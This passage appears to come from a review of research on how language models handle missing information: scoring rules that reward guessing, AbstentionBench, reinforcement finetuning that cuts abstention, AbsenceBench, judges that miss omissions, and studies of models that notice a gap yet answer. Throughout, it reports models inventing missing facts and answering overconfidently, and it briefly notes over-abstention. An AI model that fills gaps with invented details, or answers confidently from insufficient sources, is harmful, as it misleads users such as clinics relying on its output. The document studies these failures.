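Kalai and colleagues first asked the questions without any rule. They then added an instruction stating the credit for abstaining, with targets of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. At a target of 0, they told the model to make its best guess. In each table cell, the first number is the score without the method and the second is the score with it.

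| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | Penalty of 1, rule not stated | Accuracy, told to guess | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

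The method reduced errors in all four models, but it also lowered their scores in the first column, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the rule was stated, the method improved the scores at every penalty, including 3 and 9.

The third column is not quite a fair comparison. A model told to guess cannot answer "I don't know", so Kalai and colleagues had it pick the better of its two answers instead. The small gains in that column come from the second attempt. They are not evidence that a model can abstain without penalty when only accuracy counts, and the proof above rules that out.

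Stating the penalty in the question also helped without the method. With a penalty of 1, it raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. By contrast, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.46 when it was told to guess, so it had been withholding answers that were often right.

But the models did not adjust enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the method, so a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would have beaten them. Kalai and colleagues used default settings and did not equalise costs, so the table is not a reliable ranking of the models, but all four were overconfident.

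### Accuracy and restraint can part

The scores also show how often each model declined to answer. With a penalty of 1, the score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. When the rule was not stated, Gemini 3 Pro answered 71% of the questions correctly and scored 0.43, so it answered about 28% incorrectly and declined about 1%. The table gives the same calculation for the other three models, along with figures that Kalai and colleagues report directly for two smaller OpenAI models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini.

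| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, as a share of everything not right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | about 97% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | about 86% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | about 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | about 48% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 97% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 25% |

Gemini 3 Pro gave the most correct answers, but when it didn't answer correctly, it almost always gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Claude Opus 4.5 declined in about half of such cases. o4-mini also had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it made nearly four times as many errors. When told to guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini had scored lower only because it declined so often.

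The last column corresponds to the hallucination rate in AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. That rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were wrong, partly right or declined. It is easy to misread as the share of all answers that are false. Secondary reports gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86%. If those figures are right, the model gave wrong answers to 86% of the remaining 43%, or about 37% of all questions.

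SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience test memory without supplying a document, so a model could do well on either and still guess the missing dose in a letter that was cut off.

### If users want a best guess

One objection is that people often want a guess. Someone who asks what an acronym stands for may prefer a likely answer to none, and the doctor's office may find "probably 5 mg" more useful than no answer. On this view, a test that rewards guessing measures something users value.

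Kalai and colleagues reply that the question should then state that a guess is wanted. A target of 0 means the model should give its best guess, and a model that follows the stated target can guess in a quiz but decline to guess about a prescription. The harm from an error varies too much for one unstated rule to suit every case. In their example, inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift.

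Stating a confidence threshold works better for people who write tests than for people who use chatbots. Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state one, so tests without a threshold are closer to everyday use. Without one, the model has to estimate the stakes. A test could measure how well it does this by hiding the scoring rule and setting penalties to suit each question, but someone would have to decide how bad each error is. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models only rank the outcomes, placing a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one.

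The objection is also weaker against a marked inference than against a bare refusal, because a marked inference still gives the office a best guess. If responses can be scored only as right, wrong or abstaining, a marked inference has no obvious category. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest extending the tests to hedged answers.

### AbstentionBench and reasoning models

Many recent models are reasoning models, trained to write out their working before they answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that this training made the models it compared worse at handling incomplete sources, even though working through a problem gives a model more chances to notice that a figure is missing.

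The benchmark combines 20 datasets, which contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions as well as answerable ones. The study tested 20 models and sorted the questions into six kinds.

| Kind of question | Why a definite answer is not possible |
|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Nobody knows, as with unsolved problems and future events |
| False premise | The question assumes something untrue, such as leopards having wings |
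| Stale | The answer may have changed since the model's training |
| Subjective | The answer depends on a person's views, as in some moral dilemmas |
| Underspecified context | The supplied material lacks a detail that the answer needs |
| Underspecified intent | The question is unclear, for example about which country it means |

Underspecified context most resembles a gap in a source. One dataset asks about scientific papers that do not contain the answer. For another, Kirichenko and colleagues removed everything about the patient from medical questions. They also took problems from three mathematics and science tests and deleted all the text before the final question.

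A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, judged whether each response was an abstention. It counted "I don't know", requests for clarification, corrections of a false premise and answers with clear caveats. An inference about the dose would therefore probably count if it was labelled as an inference. The main measure is recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the tested model abstained.

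To check the judge, Kirichenko and colleagues labelled 300 responses by hand, used half to develop its instructions and tested it on the rest. Its decisions matched the hand labels 88% of the time. The judge was also given a label for whether each question was supposed to be unanswerable. Its instructions included a warning that this label could be unreliable, but the label might still have influenced borderline decisions.

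Qwen2.5 32B, an open model from Alibaba, had the best average recall at 0.71. GPT-4o reached 0.69. Size made little difference, with Llama 3.1 scoring 0.66 at 8 billion parameters and 0.68 at 405 billion. Results varied far more between datasets, from nearly perfect on one set of famous unknowns to nearly zero on the medical questions without patient details. On most datasets, models rarely declined to answer questions they should have answered.

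To isolate the effect of reasoning training, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from.

| Ordinary model → reasoning model | Average accuracy | Average abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B → DeepSeek R1 Distill | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0.66 → 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 32B → s1.1 | 0.75 → 0.80 | 0.71 → 0.43 |

They report an average drop in recall of 24%, which the table shows is in percentage points, since recall fell by 20 points in one pair and 28 in the other. Relative to the starting recall, the losses were 30% and 39%. The reasoning models also abstained less on mathematics and science, the subjects their training had concentrated on. They often invented the missing part of a problem and then solved it.

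Longer reasoning did not help either. Kirichenko and colleagues limited the model s1.1's reasoning to various lengths between 512 and 4,096 tokens (pieces of words). As the limit increased, the model's accuracy rose, but it abstained about as often on one set of incomplete mathematics problems and less often on another.

One reason to be careful with the 24 points is that they come from only two pairs of models. Another is that, for s1.1, the researchers inserted the words "Final Answer:" after the reasoning, which could itself push a model towards giving an answer. OpenAI's o1, another reasoning model, had a recall of 0.66, the same as the ordinary Llama 3.3, and changing how much effort o1 put into reasoning had no consistent effect.

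It is also unclear which part of the training causes the problem. DeepSeek R1 Distill learned by imitating a larger reasoning model, so it is a less direct test of reinforcement learning than Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of post-training. The last stage rewards answers that a program can verify, such as solutions to mathematics problems. It lowered average recall only from 0.67 to 0.66 in the larger model and from 0.53 to 0.51 in the smaller one. On questions with underspecified context, the smaller model's recall fell most at an earlier stage, when it learned from example answers. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the examples included too few incomplete questions.

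All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the recall figures may not hold for current models. The SimpleQA results partly update them. GPT-5-mini and o4-mini are both reasoning models, but the newer GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% of the questions while o4-mini declined 2.6%, so a reasoning model can abstain often. Still, the overconfidence of the four larger models at high penalties shows that the problem persisted in February 2026. Neither result shows how well newer models handle missing context, because SimpleQA does not test it.

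### The hallucination tax

Reinforcement learning can reproduce right-or-wrong scoring exactly. If every training problem has a solution and only correct solutions earn a reward, "I don't know" never earns anything. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) tested the effect of such training on how often a model abstains.

They trained four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 problems, mostly from mathematics competitions. Each problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer. The reward was 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one or a refusal. They then tested the models on unanswerable questions from three sets. UMWP contains school-style mathematics problems, SelfAware contains general questions such as where all aliens are located, and the third was a new set of their own.

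All four models declined less often after training, and in some cases the rate fell by more than 80%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, declined 30% of the unanswerable UMWP problems before training and 8% after. Shi and colleagues call this loss the hallucination tax. The models were not cautious even before training, when Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct attempted 70% of those problems.

One example from Shi and colleagues shows how a model fills a gap in a problem. In the original problem, someone erases one number from a list of consecutive positive integers beginning with 1, and the average of the rest is 35 7/17. The task is to find the erased number, which is 7. Shi and colleagues removed the statement that the numbers begin with 1. The trained model assumed that there were 18 numbers, though nothing in the problem supported this, and answered 37. Its arithmetic was correct, since 37 fits if the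 numbers run from 27 to 44, but 21 also fits if they run from 18 to 52.

Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward. The table shows how often each model declined unanswerable questions after ordinary training and after training on this mixture.

| Model | UMWP | SelfAware | New set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 1% → 73% |
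| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 2% → 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 0% → 75% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 0% → 1% |

The scoring was still right-or-wrong, but some problems, like the question about the bombing, now had "I don't know" as their right answer. This supports the argument about incentives more directly than the survey of benchmarks does, because the researchers changed the reward and watched the behaviour change. The smallest model barely responded until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training.

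The mixture lowered accuracy on answerable school mathematics by up to 5 percentage points, and on a set of 40 competition problems by 3 to 10 points. When half the training problems were unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy dropped from about 55% to 45%. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the unanswerable versions of the training problems, and about 13% of the sample that Shi and colleagues checked did not meet their standard.

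They interpret the SelfAware results as a sign that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge, since the training involved only mathematics, but the 99% score could partly reflect over-abstention. The SelfAware questions in their test were all unanswerable, and the answerable questions were all mathematics, so a model that simply declined every general question would have scored 100% on SelfAware.

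## Whether models recognise that a text lacks something

A model can report a gap only if it recognises that something is missing, and how hard this is depends on what the model is given and asked. Suppose a doctor's office gives it both a complete discharge letter and a cut-off scan of that letter, and asks which lines the scan lacks. The model only has to compare two texts. If the office provides just the scan and asks for the dose of a drug, the model must judge whether the page answers the question. If the office asks for a summary and never mentions the dose, the model must notice by itself that the letter breaks off. Researchers have measured the first two abilities well, but the third much less.

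### Finding deleted lines with the original alongside

In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave models an original document and a copy with about 10% of its lines deleted, and asked them to list the missing lines. A simple program could do this perfectly. The 4,302 items are poems, number sequences and code changes. The poems run from 100 to 1,000 lines, and the prompt describes a student who is reciting from memory and wants to know which lines are missing. The number sequences rise, fall or follow a random order. For example, a model might see 117, 121, 125, 129 and then 117, 125, 129. The code changes come from GitHub and show which lines somebody added to a program or removed from it.

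A model could list every missing line by copying out the whole original, so the score also penalises lines that the model lists wrongly. Precision, *P*, is the share of the listed lines that really were missing. Recall, *R*, is the share of the missing lines that the model listed. The score, called F1, is

2*PR*/(*P* + *R*)

and Fu and colleagues calculate it from all the lines in a domain pooled together. Copying out an original that has lost 10% of its lines gives a recall of 100% and a precision of 10%, for a score of about 18%. The table shows some of the 14 models they tested.

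| Model | Average | Code changes | Poems | Number sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 71.2 | 30.9 | 87.3 | 95.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 69.6 | 40.0 | 72.7 | 96.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9 | 35.7 | 73.5 | 91.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3 | 36.2 | 54.3 | 57.5 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 39.4 | 38.4 | 48.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with reasoning | 30.4 | 23.1 | 38.7 | 29.5 |
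| Mixtral 8x7B | 14.7 | 17.3 | 4.9 | 21.9 |

No model scored above 40 on code changes. Mixtral would have scored higher on the poems by simply copying them out. But it gets a perfect score at the same length on the "needle in a haystack" test, which asks a model to find an out-of-place sentence in a long text.

Reasoning before answering raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's average score from 63.6 to 71.2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 66.9 to 69.6. It also added about 8,000 tokens per item, more than the length of the average prompt. Fu and colleagues suspect that the models were rewriting the document while reasoning to find the gaps.

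### Why deletions are harder to find than insertions

Fu and colleagues also ran the reverse test on three of the models, inserting lines from the Harry Potter books instead of deleting lines. The models scored about 99.5% on the poems and at least 86.2% on the code changes, so the number of edits cannot explain the poor results on deletions. But the comparison is uneven, because a sentence about Harry Potter looks odd in the middle of a program, and a model can spot it without consulting the original. A deletion leaves two ordinary lines next to each other.

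Their own explanation concerns attention, the mechanism by which these models draw on earlier text. For each token, the model computes a query, compares it with a key for every position processed so far, and takes most of its information from the positions whose keys match best. A deleted line has no position in the copy, so there is no key there for the model to attend to.

To test this, Fu and colleagues marked each deletion with a placeholder, the words "missing line" in angle brackets. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score without reasoning rose from 66.9 to 83.3, GPT-4.1-mini's from 35.5 to 52.1 and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40.2 to 62.1. A row of underscores also helped, but less. Fu and colleagues report the gain from the "missing line" placeholder as 41.9%, which is relative to the starting scores and amounts to about 18 points.

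These results fit the attention hypothesis, but they would also fit most other explanations. A placeholder shows the model where each deletion is, so it can look up that place in the original instead of checking hundreds of lines. Even with placeholders, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 64.9 on code changes, so locating the gaps was not its only problem. The deleted line also still has a key in the original. The difficulty may be in checking whether each line of the original has a match in the copy. Fu and colleagues call their explanation an initial hypothesis and ask for studies of what happens inside the models.

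Performance can also depend on where the instructions appear. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on a set of poems fell from 78.8 to 66.1 when the instructions came after the two documents instead of before them, though its score on code changes barely moved. The drop suggests that the difficulty may not be a fixed inability to attend to gaps.

Fu and colleagues varied the share of deleted lines between zero and a half and found that models did worse with fewer deletions, most clearly on poems and number sequences. They suggest this may be because heavy deletion produces runs of consecutive missing lines. Once a model has found the start of a run, it can keep copying from the original until it reaches a line that is still in the copy. With light deletion, most gaps are a single line, and the model has to find each one separately.

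Part of this pattern could come from the scoring. Suppose a model finds every missing line in a 100-line poem but also wrongly lists five lines that are present. It scores 80% if 10 lines are missing and 95% if 50 are. Copying out the entire poem scores 18% in the first case and 67% in the second. A model that was equally good at finding few or many deletions would therefore appear to do worse with few.

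### A rerun on a newer model

*Croissant Tasks* (2026), which proposes a standard way of describing evaluations, reran the benchmark on Claude 4 Sonnet. A coding agent (a language model that writes and runs programs) built the test from the original paper. The newer model scored 98.6 on poems and 100 on number sequences, but 44.7 on code changes.

On code, Claude 4 Sonnet listed 99.9% of the deleted lines, but only 28.8% of the lines it listed had been deleted. It named about 13 lines per item when fewer than 4 were missing. Its low score came from listing too many lines rather than failing to find the missing ones, and we would not expect this from the attention hypothesis. The wording of the prompt also had a large effect. With a more general prompt, written without access to the original paper, the model listed twice as many lines and scored 23.4.

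Some of the rerun's improvement over 2025 comes from the procedure rather than the model. On the first attempt the pooled score was only 71.3, because the model stopped following its instructions on long prompts. It reached 96.1 after the agent split the run into batches, added checks on the output and repeated the batches that failed. Claude 4 Sonnet is a 2025 model, so its scores are at best a rough minimum for what current models can do.

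Fu and colleagues warned that solving their benchmark would not show that models handle missing information well in general. The deletions are word for word, and the model is always given the original text along with the edited version.

### Omissions from a reworded text

Checking a summary against its source is harder than comparing two copies, because the wording differs throughout and the summary is supposed to leave out much of the source. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) studied this with clinical notes that programs write from recordings of consultations. Clinics and vendors often check such notes with a judge, a second language model that reads the transcript and the note and flags problems.

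Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of notes. In 298 pairs, one note was complete and the other lacked a fact from the transcript, such as an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin. In the other 202, one note contained an added or altered detail. They tested eight versions of a judge, which differed in whether the prompt asked about missing information, whether the judge gave a verdict or a score, and whether it judged once or eight times.

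The main measure is how often a judge rates the flawed note below its intact counterpart, with ties counting as half, so that guessing gives 0.5. The eight versions of the judge scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered details, but 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. Asking the judge about omissions mostly made it report more problems in general. One version that had to say whether the note was complete flagged 40% of the notes with an omission and 32% of the intact ones.

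Results improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The table compares the best of the eight judges with two methods that did this, one in a single prompt and one in separate steps.

| Method | Flagged notes with an omission | Flagged intact notes |
|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary judge | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| List and check, separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% |
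| List and check, single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Listing works rather like a placeholder because it gives the model something specific to look for, as in "Is the clindamycin allergy in the note?" rather than "Is anything missing?" Unlike a placeholder, a list can be made without knowing where the gap is. This is better evidence for the general idea that models check for presence more easily than absence, although it is only weak evidence about attention in particular.

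The single list-and-check prompt also did better with reasoning, scoring 0.669 on omissions when the model could reason at length and 0.546 when it could not reason. All eight ordinary judges ran without reasoning, so their scores probably understate what the same model could do with it. A judge from Google's Gemini family also did better. One version caught about 20% of the omissions with false alarms below 4%, though it still handled added details far better. Fox and colleagues note that this judge could not run without reasoning, so the comparison changes both the model and the use of reasoning.

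Another caution is that the lead author works at Composo, and the study includes a judge that the team uses in its own production system, although that judge did badly. Also, some of the "omissions" were facts that the note still stated elsewhere. The best ordinary judge detected these no better than chance, but a reader could still find the facts in the note, so it is debatable whether the judge missed anything.

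### Judging whether a passage answers a question

When there is no original to compare a text with, a model can tell from a question what information to look for. Reading tests have used this for years, and SQuAD 2.0 (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) made unanswerable questions a standard part of them. It added more than 50,000 questions that the accompanying passages could not answer, written to resemble the answerable ones. A system had to decline these questions to score well, so matching words in the question to words in the passage was no longer enough.

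Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, applied the idea to systems that retrieve documents before answering. They call a context sufficient for a question if it supports a plausible answer. "Plausible" means only that the answer is of the right kind, such as a place for a question about someone's birthplace. The context is insufficient if it is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory.

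The definition of sufficiency does not depend on whether an answer is true. A discharge letter that gave the dose as 50 mg because of a typing error would still be sufficient, since the definition concerns what the text supports. It also differs from the "according to" test of Rashkin and colleagues, which checks whether a source supports a given statement. The sufficiency definition doesn't require an answer to check, so a system can apply it before responding.

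Joren and colleagues discuss some borderline cases. A passage saying that Ali lives in Paris does not establish which country he lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The country becomes clear if the passage adds that he took a train from Paris to Marseille last weekend. A passage saying that Bob's mother was born in New York does not establish where Bob was born.

They labelled 115 pairs of questions and passages by hand and deliberately included difficult cases, such as passages that discuss the right person but omit the fact asked for. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with the hand labels 93% of the time when prompted with one worked example, and 87% of the time with none. Searching the passage for the correct answer, which requires knowing that answer in advance, matched the labels 81% of the time.

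A model from 2024 could therefore usually tell whether a passage was sufficient when asked directly. The next table shows how models responded when they had to answer the questions in the hand-labelled set. All of these models are now out of date, so the figures illustrate a pattern rather than the performance of current products.

| Model | Sufficient: right / declined / wrong | Insufficient: right / declined / wrong |
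|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% / 1.6% / 14.3% | 9.6% / 50.0% / 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% / 4.8% / 12.7% | 23.1% / 61.5% / 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% / 11.1% / 3.2% | 9.6% / 53.8% / 36.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8% / 4.8% / 17.5% | 7.7% / 73.1% / 19.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4% / 3.2% / 25.4% | 9.6% / 55.8% / 34.6% |

A model that can detect a gap may answer anyway. Gemini 1.5 Pro was good at identifying insufficient passages, but it gave wrong answers to 40.4% of the questions that came with them. Still, every model declined far more often when the passage was insufficient. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made few errors when the passage was sufficient, but it over-abstained, declining 11.1% of those questions. Only 52 of the 115 passages were insufficient, so one question changes a model's rate on them by about 2 percentage points, and small differences between models mean little.

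Joren and colleagues also report that retrieval made models less willing to abstain. On FreshQA, a set of questions whose answers change over time, Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question when it had no documents and 18.6% when it had them. The researchers suggest that having any context makes a model more confident. But the documents were sufficient for 77.4% of the questions, so a model that relied only on them and always recognised when they were insufficient would have declined about 23%. Gemini's rate was close to that, so judging whether it was overconfident requires knowing how many of its answers were to questions with insufficient documents.

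### Right answers from insufficient passages

Joren and colleagues then used a model to label about 1,450 questions from three established test sets. The leading models correctly answered between a third and three fifths of the questions labelled as having insufficient passages.

There are several reasons for this. Some questions are easy to guess. A guesser has an even chance of correctly answering "Is there a total eclipse in the United States this year?", and nearly as good a chance of picking which of two bands has more members. The model learned the answers to other questions in training. Sometimes it combines information in the passage with what it already knows. For example, one question asked about an actress's role in the sitcom *Married... with Children*, and the passage named the actresses in a film but not their television roles. The model that labelled the passages also made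 mistakes.

Other cases show that there is no clear line between sufficient and insufficient texts. One question asks who first voiced the character whose series includes *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. The passage says that this is a video game and that Walt Disney voiced Mickey Mouse in cartoons, but not that the game belongs to the Mickey Mouse series. It was labelled "insufficient", though many readers would infer the link to the series from the game's title.

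Joren and colleagues think that knowledge from training explains most of the correct answers. It does not explain all of them, because some remained after they removed the questions a model could answer without a passage.

These results make accuracy a poor measure of whether a model recognises gaps, because a right answer drawn from memory looks the same as one copied from the passage. If a test scores only whether answers are right, a model that fills gaps correctly from memory can appear to have read carefully.

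### Claims that go beyond the cited source

A citation implies that the source contains the claim. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests how often this is true. The benchmark starts from 950 questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. The model under test has to cite sources for its factual claims, while another language model plays the user and asks follow-up questions.

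Outside the programming questions, an automated judge splits each response into separate claims. It checks whether the cited source exists and matches the details given, and then whether the source supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. In one example, a model cited the paper on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and said that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge. The reference was correct, but the paper says that the answers should not change over time.

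With web search, Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest hallucination rate of the configurations tested, at around 30%. Without search, its rate was about 60%. Unsupported content is the error readers are least likely to catch, because the link works and the paper is on the right subject.

A model that describes a full paper after seeing only its abstract or a search excerpt is filling a source gap. This could explain some of the unsupported claims, but the hallucination rate does not distinguish them from claims where the model had the relevant passage and misread it. Fetching the complete paper would help only with the source gaps.

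The judge has a similar problem. It can fetch whole papers, but it selects about 1,500 words of evidence for each claim. If the selection omits the supporting sentence, the judge may wrongly call the claim unsupported. Fan and colleagues compared the judge with two human annotators on more than 120 claims from ten responses. It agreed with them on 97.0% of the reference checks but only 87.9% of the content checks. The annotators agreed with each other on 92.5% of the content checks. They needed about ten hours because they had to understand the papers first.

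### Gaps that nobody has pointed out

In all these tests, something directs the model towards the gap: an original to compare with, an instruction to look for omissions, or a question whose answer is not in the passage. A doctor's office that asks for a summary of the cut-off letter provides none of these.

Williams and colleagues' San Francisco study of emergency notes comes closest to this situation, because nobody told GPT-4 where de-identification had removed text. But the study counted invented details in the summaries and did not measure how often GPT-4 pointed out a gap or left it unfilled.

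*When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) studies the related problem of when a missing statement justifies the answer "no". If a complete list of a patient's medicines does not include warfarin, the patient presumably does not take it. If the list is the first page of two, the right answer is that we can't tell. The study compares how Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B and Claude Haiku 4.5 treat missing support by default and when the prompt states the rule for interpreting it. The default condition is the relevant one here, because people rarely tell a model what an omission would mean. Even in that condition, though, a question directs the model to a particular fact.

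Joren and colleagues acknowledge that their work covers only questions, though summaries raise the same issue. Their example is a request to summarise the reviews of five-star hotels in Mallorca. The supplied text might contain no reviews, or only reviews of hotels with fewer stars, and a helpful model would point this out without being asked.

None of the studies above has everything needed to test directly whether models notice missing text. A direct test would give models documents with a missing page or a failed scan, assign an ordinary task without mentioning completeness, and count how often the responses mention the gap. It would also need intact versions of the same documents to measure false alarms, because a model that gave a warning about every document would flag every gap.

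A model would find it especially difficult to notice that a discharge letter's second page is missing if nothing on the first page refers to it. The model could only compare the letter with what such letters usually contain, such as a follow-up appointment. But some patients have no follow-up appointment, and a long list of expected items produces many false alarms. Fox and colleagues tried a method that checked each note for about 62 facts from the transcript, and it flagged 98.7% of the intact notes.

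## Why a model that has noticed a gap may still answer

Joren and colleagues tested separately whether Gemini 1.5 Pro could recognise an insufficient passage and whether it declined to answer from one, so their results do not show whether the model noticed the gap while answering. This is easier to check in reasoning models because they write out their working. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) searched this working for signs that a model had noticed missing information but still given a definite answer.

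The detection-to-abstention gap is the difference between how often a model notices missing information and how often it then abstains. A model counts as noticing only if its response states or implies that something needed is missing.

### Measuring detection and abstention separately

Gu and colleagues used mathematics problems with a premise removed and four sets of questions from AbstentionBench, including one on medical diagnosis. A language model judged whether each response detected the missing information and, using a separate prompt, whether it abstained. Five people labelled 300 responses for each task, and the judge matched their labels about 96% of the time on both.

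The closed and open models in the study solved most of the complete problems but abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of the incomplete ones. Gu and colleagues then trained two open models with reinforcement learning on a mixture of complete and incomplete problems, rewarding them for abstaining on the incomplete ones. The table shows the results on incomplete problems. The last two columns are calculated from the others on the assumption that a model never abstains without noticing the gap, which held in all 200 abstentions that annotators checked.

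| Model | Noticed | Abstained | Abstained, as a share of noticed | Noticed but answered | Did not notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 45.3% | 18.6% | 41.1% | 26.7% | 54.7% |
| The same, after training | 64.7% | 52.7% | 81.4% | 12.0% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 52.9% | 21.1% | 40.0% | 31.8% | 47.1% |
| The same, after training | 69.4% | 63.6% | 91.7% | 5.8% | 30.6% |

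Before training, both models still answered about six times in ten when they noticed that something was missing. But they failed to notice the gap even more often. If the DeepSeek model had abstained every time it noticed a gap, it would still have answered more than half of the incomplete questions.

The paper gives the trained Qwen3 model's detection rate as 77.8% in its discussion of the problem but 69.4% in its main results. The abstention rate is 63.6%, so the gap between detection and abstention is 14 points with the first figure and 6 with the second. The reported 91.7% fits only the second figure, so the smaller gap is probably correct.

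The training reward may explain part of what remained. A model earned 1 point for abstaining on an incomplete question or solving a complete one, nothing for a wrong answer, and −1 for abstaining on a complete question. Suppose a model assigns probability *q* to a question being incomplete and is sure it could solve the question if it were complete. Abstaining then has an expected reward of *q* − (1 − *q*), or 2*q* − 1, while answering has an expected reward of 1 − *q*, so abstaining is better only when *q* is above two thirds. A model that was 60% sure a premise was missing might well mention this in its working, but it would earn 0.4 on average by answering and 0.2 by abstaining.

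Instructions also affect whether a model answers. When a prompt told the untrained DeepSeek model to check first whether it had all the necessary information, it abstained in 93% of the cases where it noticed a gap, compared with 41% without the instruction. The model was evidently able to abstain, but without the instruction it often did not treat a missing premise as a reason to do so. Judge-Then-Solve, the training method that Gu and colleagues propose, builds a similar check into the start of the model's reasoning.

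Some responses in the "noticed but answered" column may be better than they look. In one problem, Jenny gives a third of a pizza to Bill and a quarter to Mark, then eats two slices, and the model must say how many are left without being told the total. "If the pizza had 12 slices, 3 are left" is a marked inference that shows the reader exactly what is missing. The human annotators had instructions to count any response that assumed an unstated condition as an answer, so the measure may not distinguish this response from a bare "3".

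Detection rates may also be somewhat too high. The judge's prompt stated that each question lacked necessary information, which could make the judge more likely to count a vague remark as a detection.

### What models write between noticing and answering

According to Gu and colleagues, models that have noticed a gap often keep returning to the missing premise, try out possible values and waver between abstaining and answering. Before training, the DeepSeek model wrote an average of 2,606 tokens on incomplete questions, compared with 1,687 on complete ones.

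Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, examined what such reasoning leads to. They gave five open reasoning models (7 to 14 billion parameters) unanswerable problems from Shi, Zhao and Song's set. The prompt told the models not to add assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if information was missing. The table shows the outcomes for three of the models.

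| Model | Abstained correctly | Gave an invented answer | Reached no conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% | 27.8% | 55.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% | 25.0% | 53.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 16.6% | 36.3% |

All three models reached their length limit more often than they invented an answer. One problem asked for the value of [(1 ⊗ 2) ⊗ 3] − [1 ⊗ (2 ⊗ 3)] without defining the operation ⊗. One model wrote that the problem might not give enough information, then quoted it again and raised the possibility that the operation was associative, which would have made the answer zero. The response ended without an answer, but it shows how an assumption that is consistent with a problem, but not stated in it, can make an incomplete problem solvable.

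A model can invent missing details without visible hesitation. In a problem about an appliance advertised on television, the model listed as part of the offer a $9.99 handling charge that the problem never mentioned, and used it to calculate its answer. Gu and colleagues describe a similar case in geometry. The question asked how likely three points are to lie within a certain distance of each other but did not say how the points were chosen. The DeepSeek model assumed a standard set-up and started calculating.

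Entropy measures the model's uncertainty at each token. It is zero when one token is certain and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. The measured average was 0.26, compared with 0.69 for an even choice between two tokens. A model can therefore fill a gap with little uncertainty about each token it writes, particularly when the problem resembles many others.

To test whether models had noticed the gap even in attempts that failed, Liu and colleagues interrupted those attempts and asked for an immediate answer. The models could then correctly abstain in more than half of the attempts that had reached no conclusion, and in a smaller share of those that had ended in an invented answer. At each interruption, the researchers also asked why the question was unanswerable, and the models often gave the right reason. But this prompt reveals that the question is unanswerable, so a model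 might have found the flaw only because it was told to look for one.

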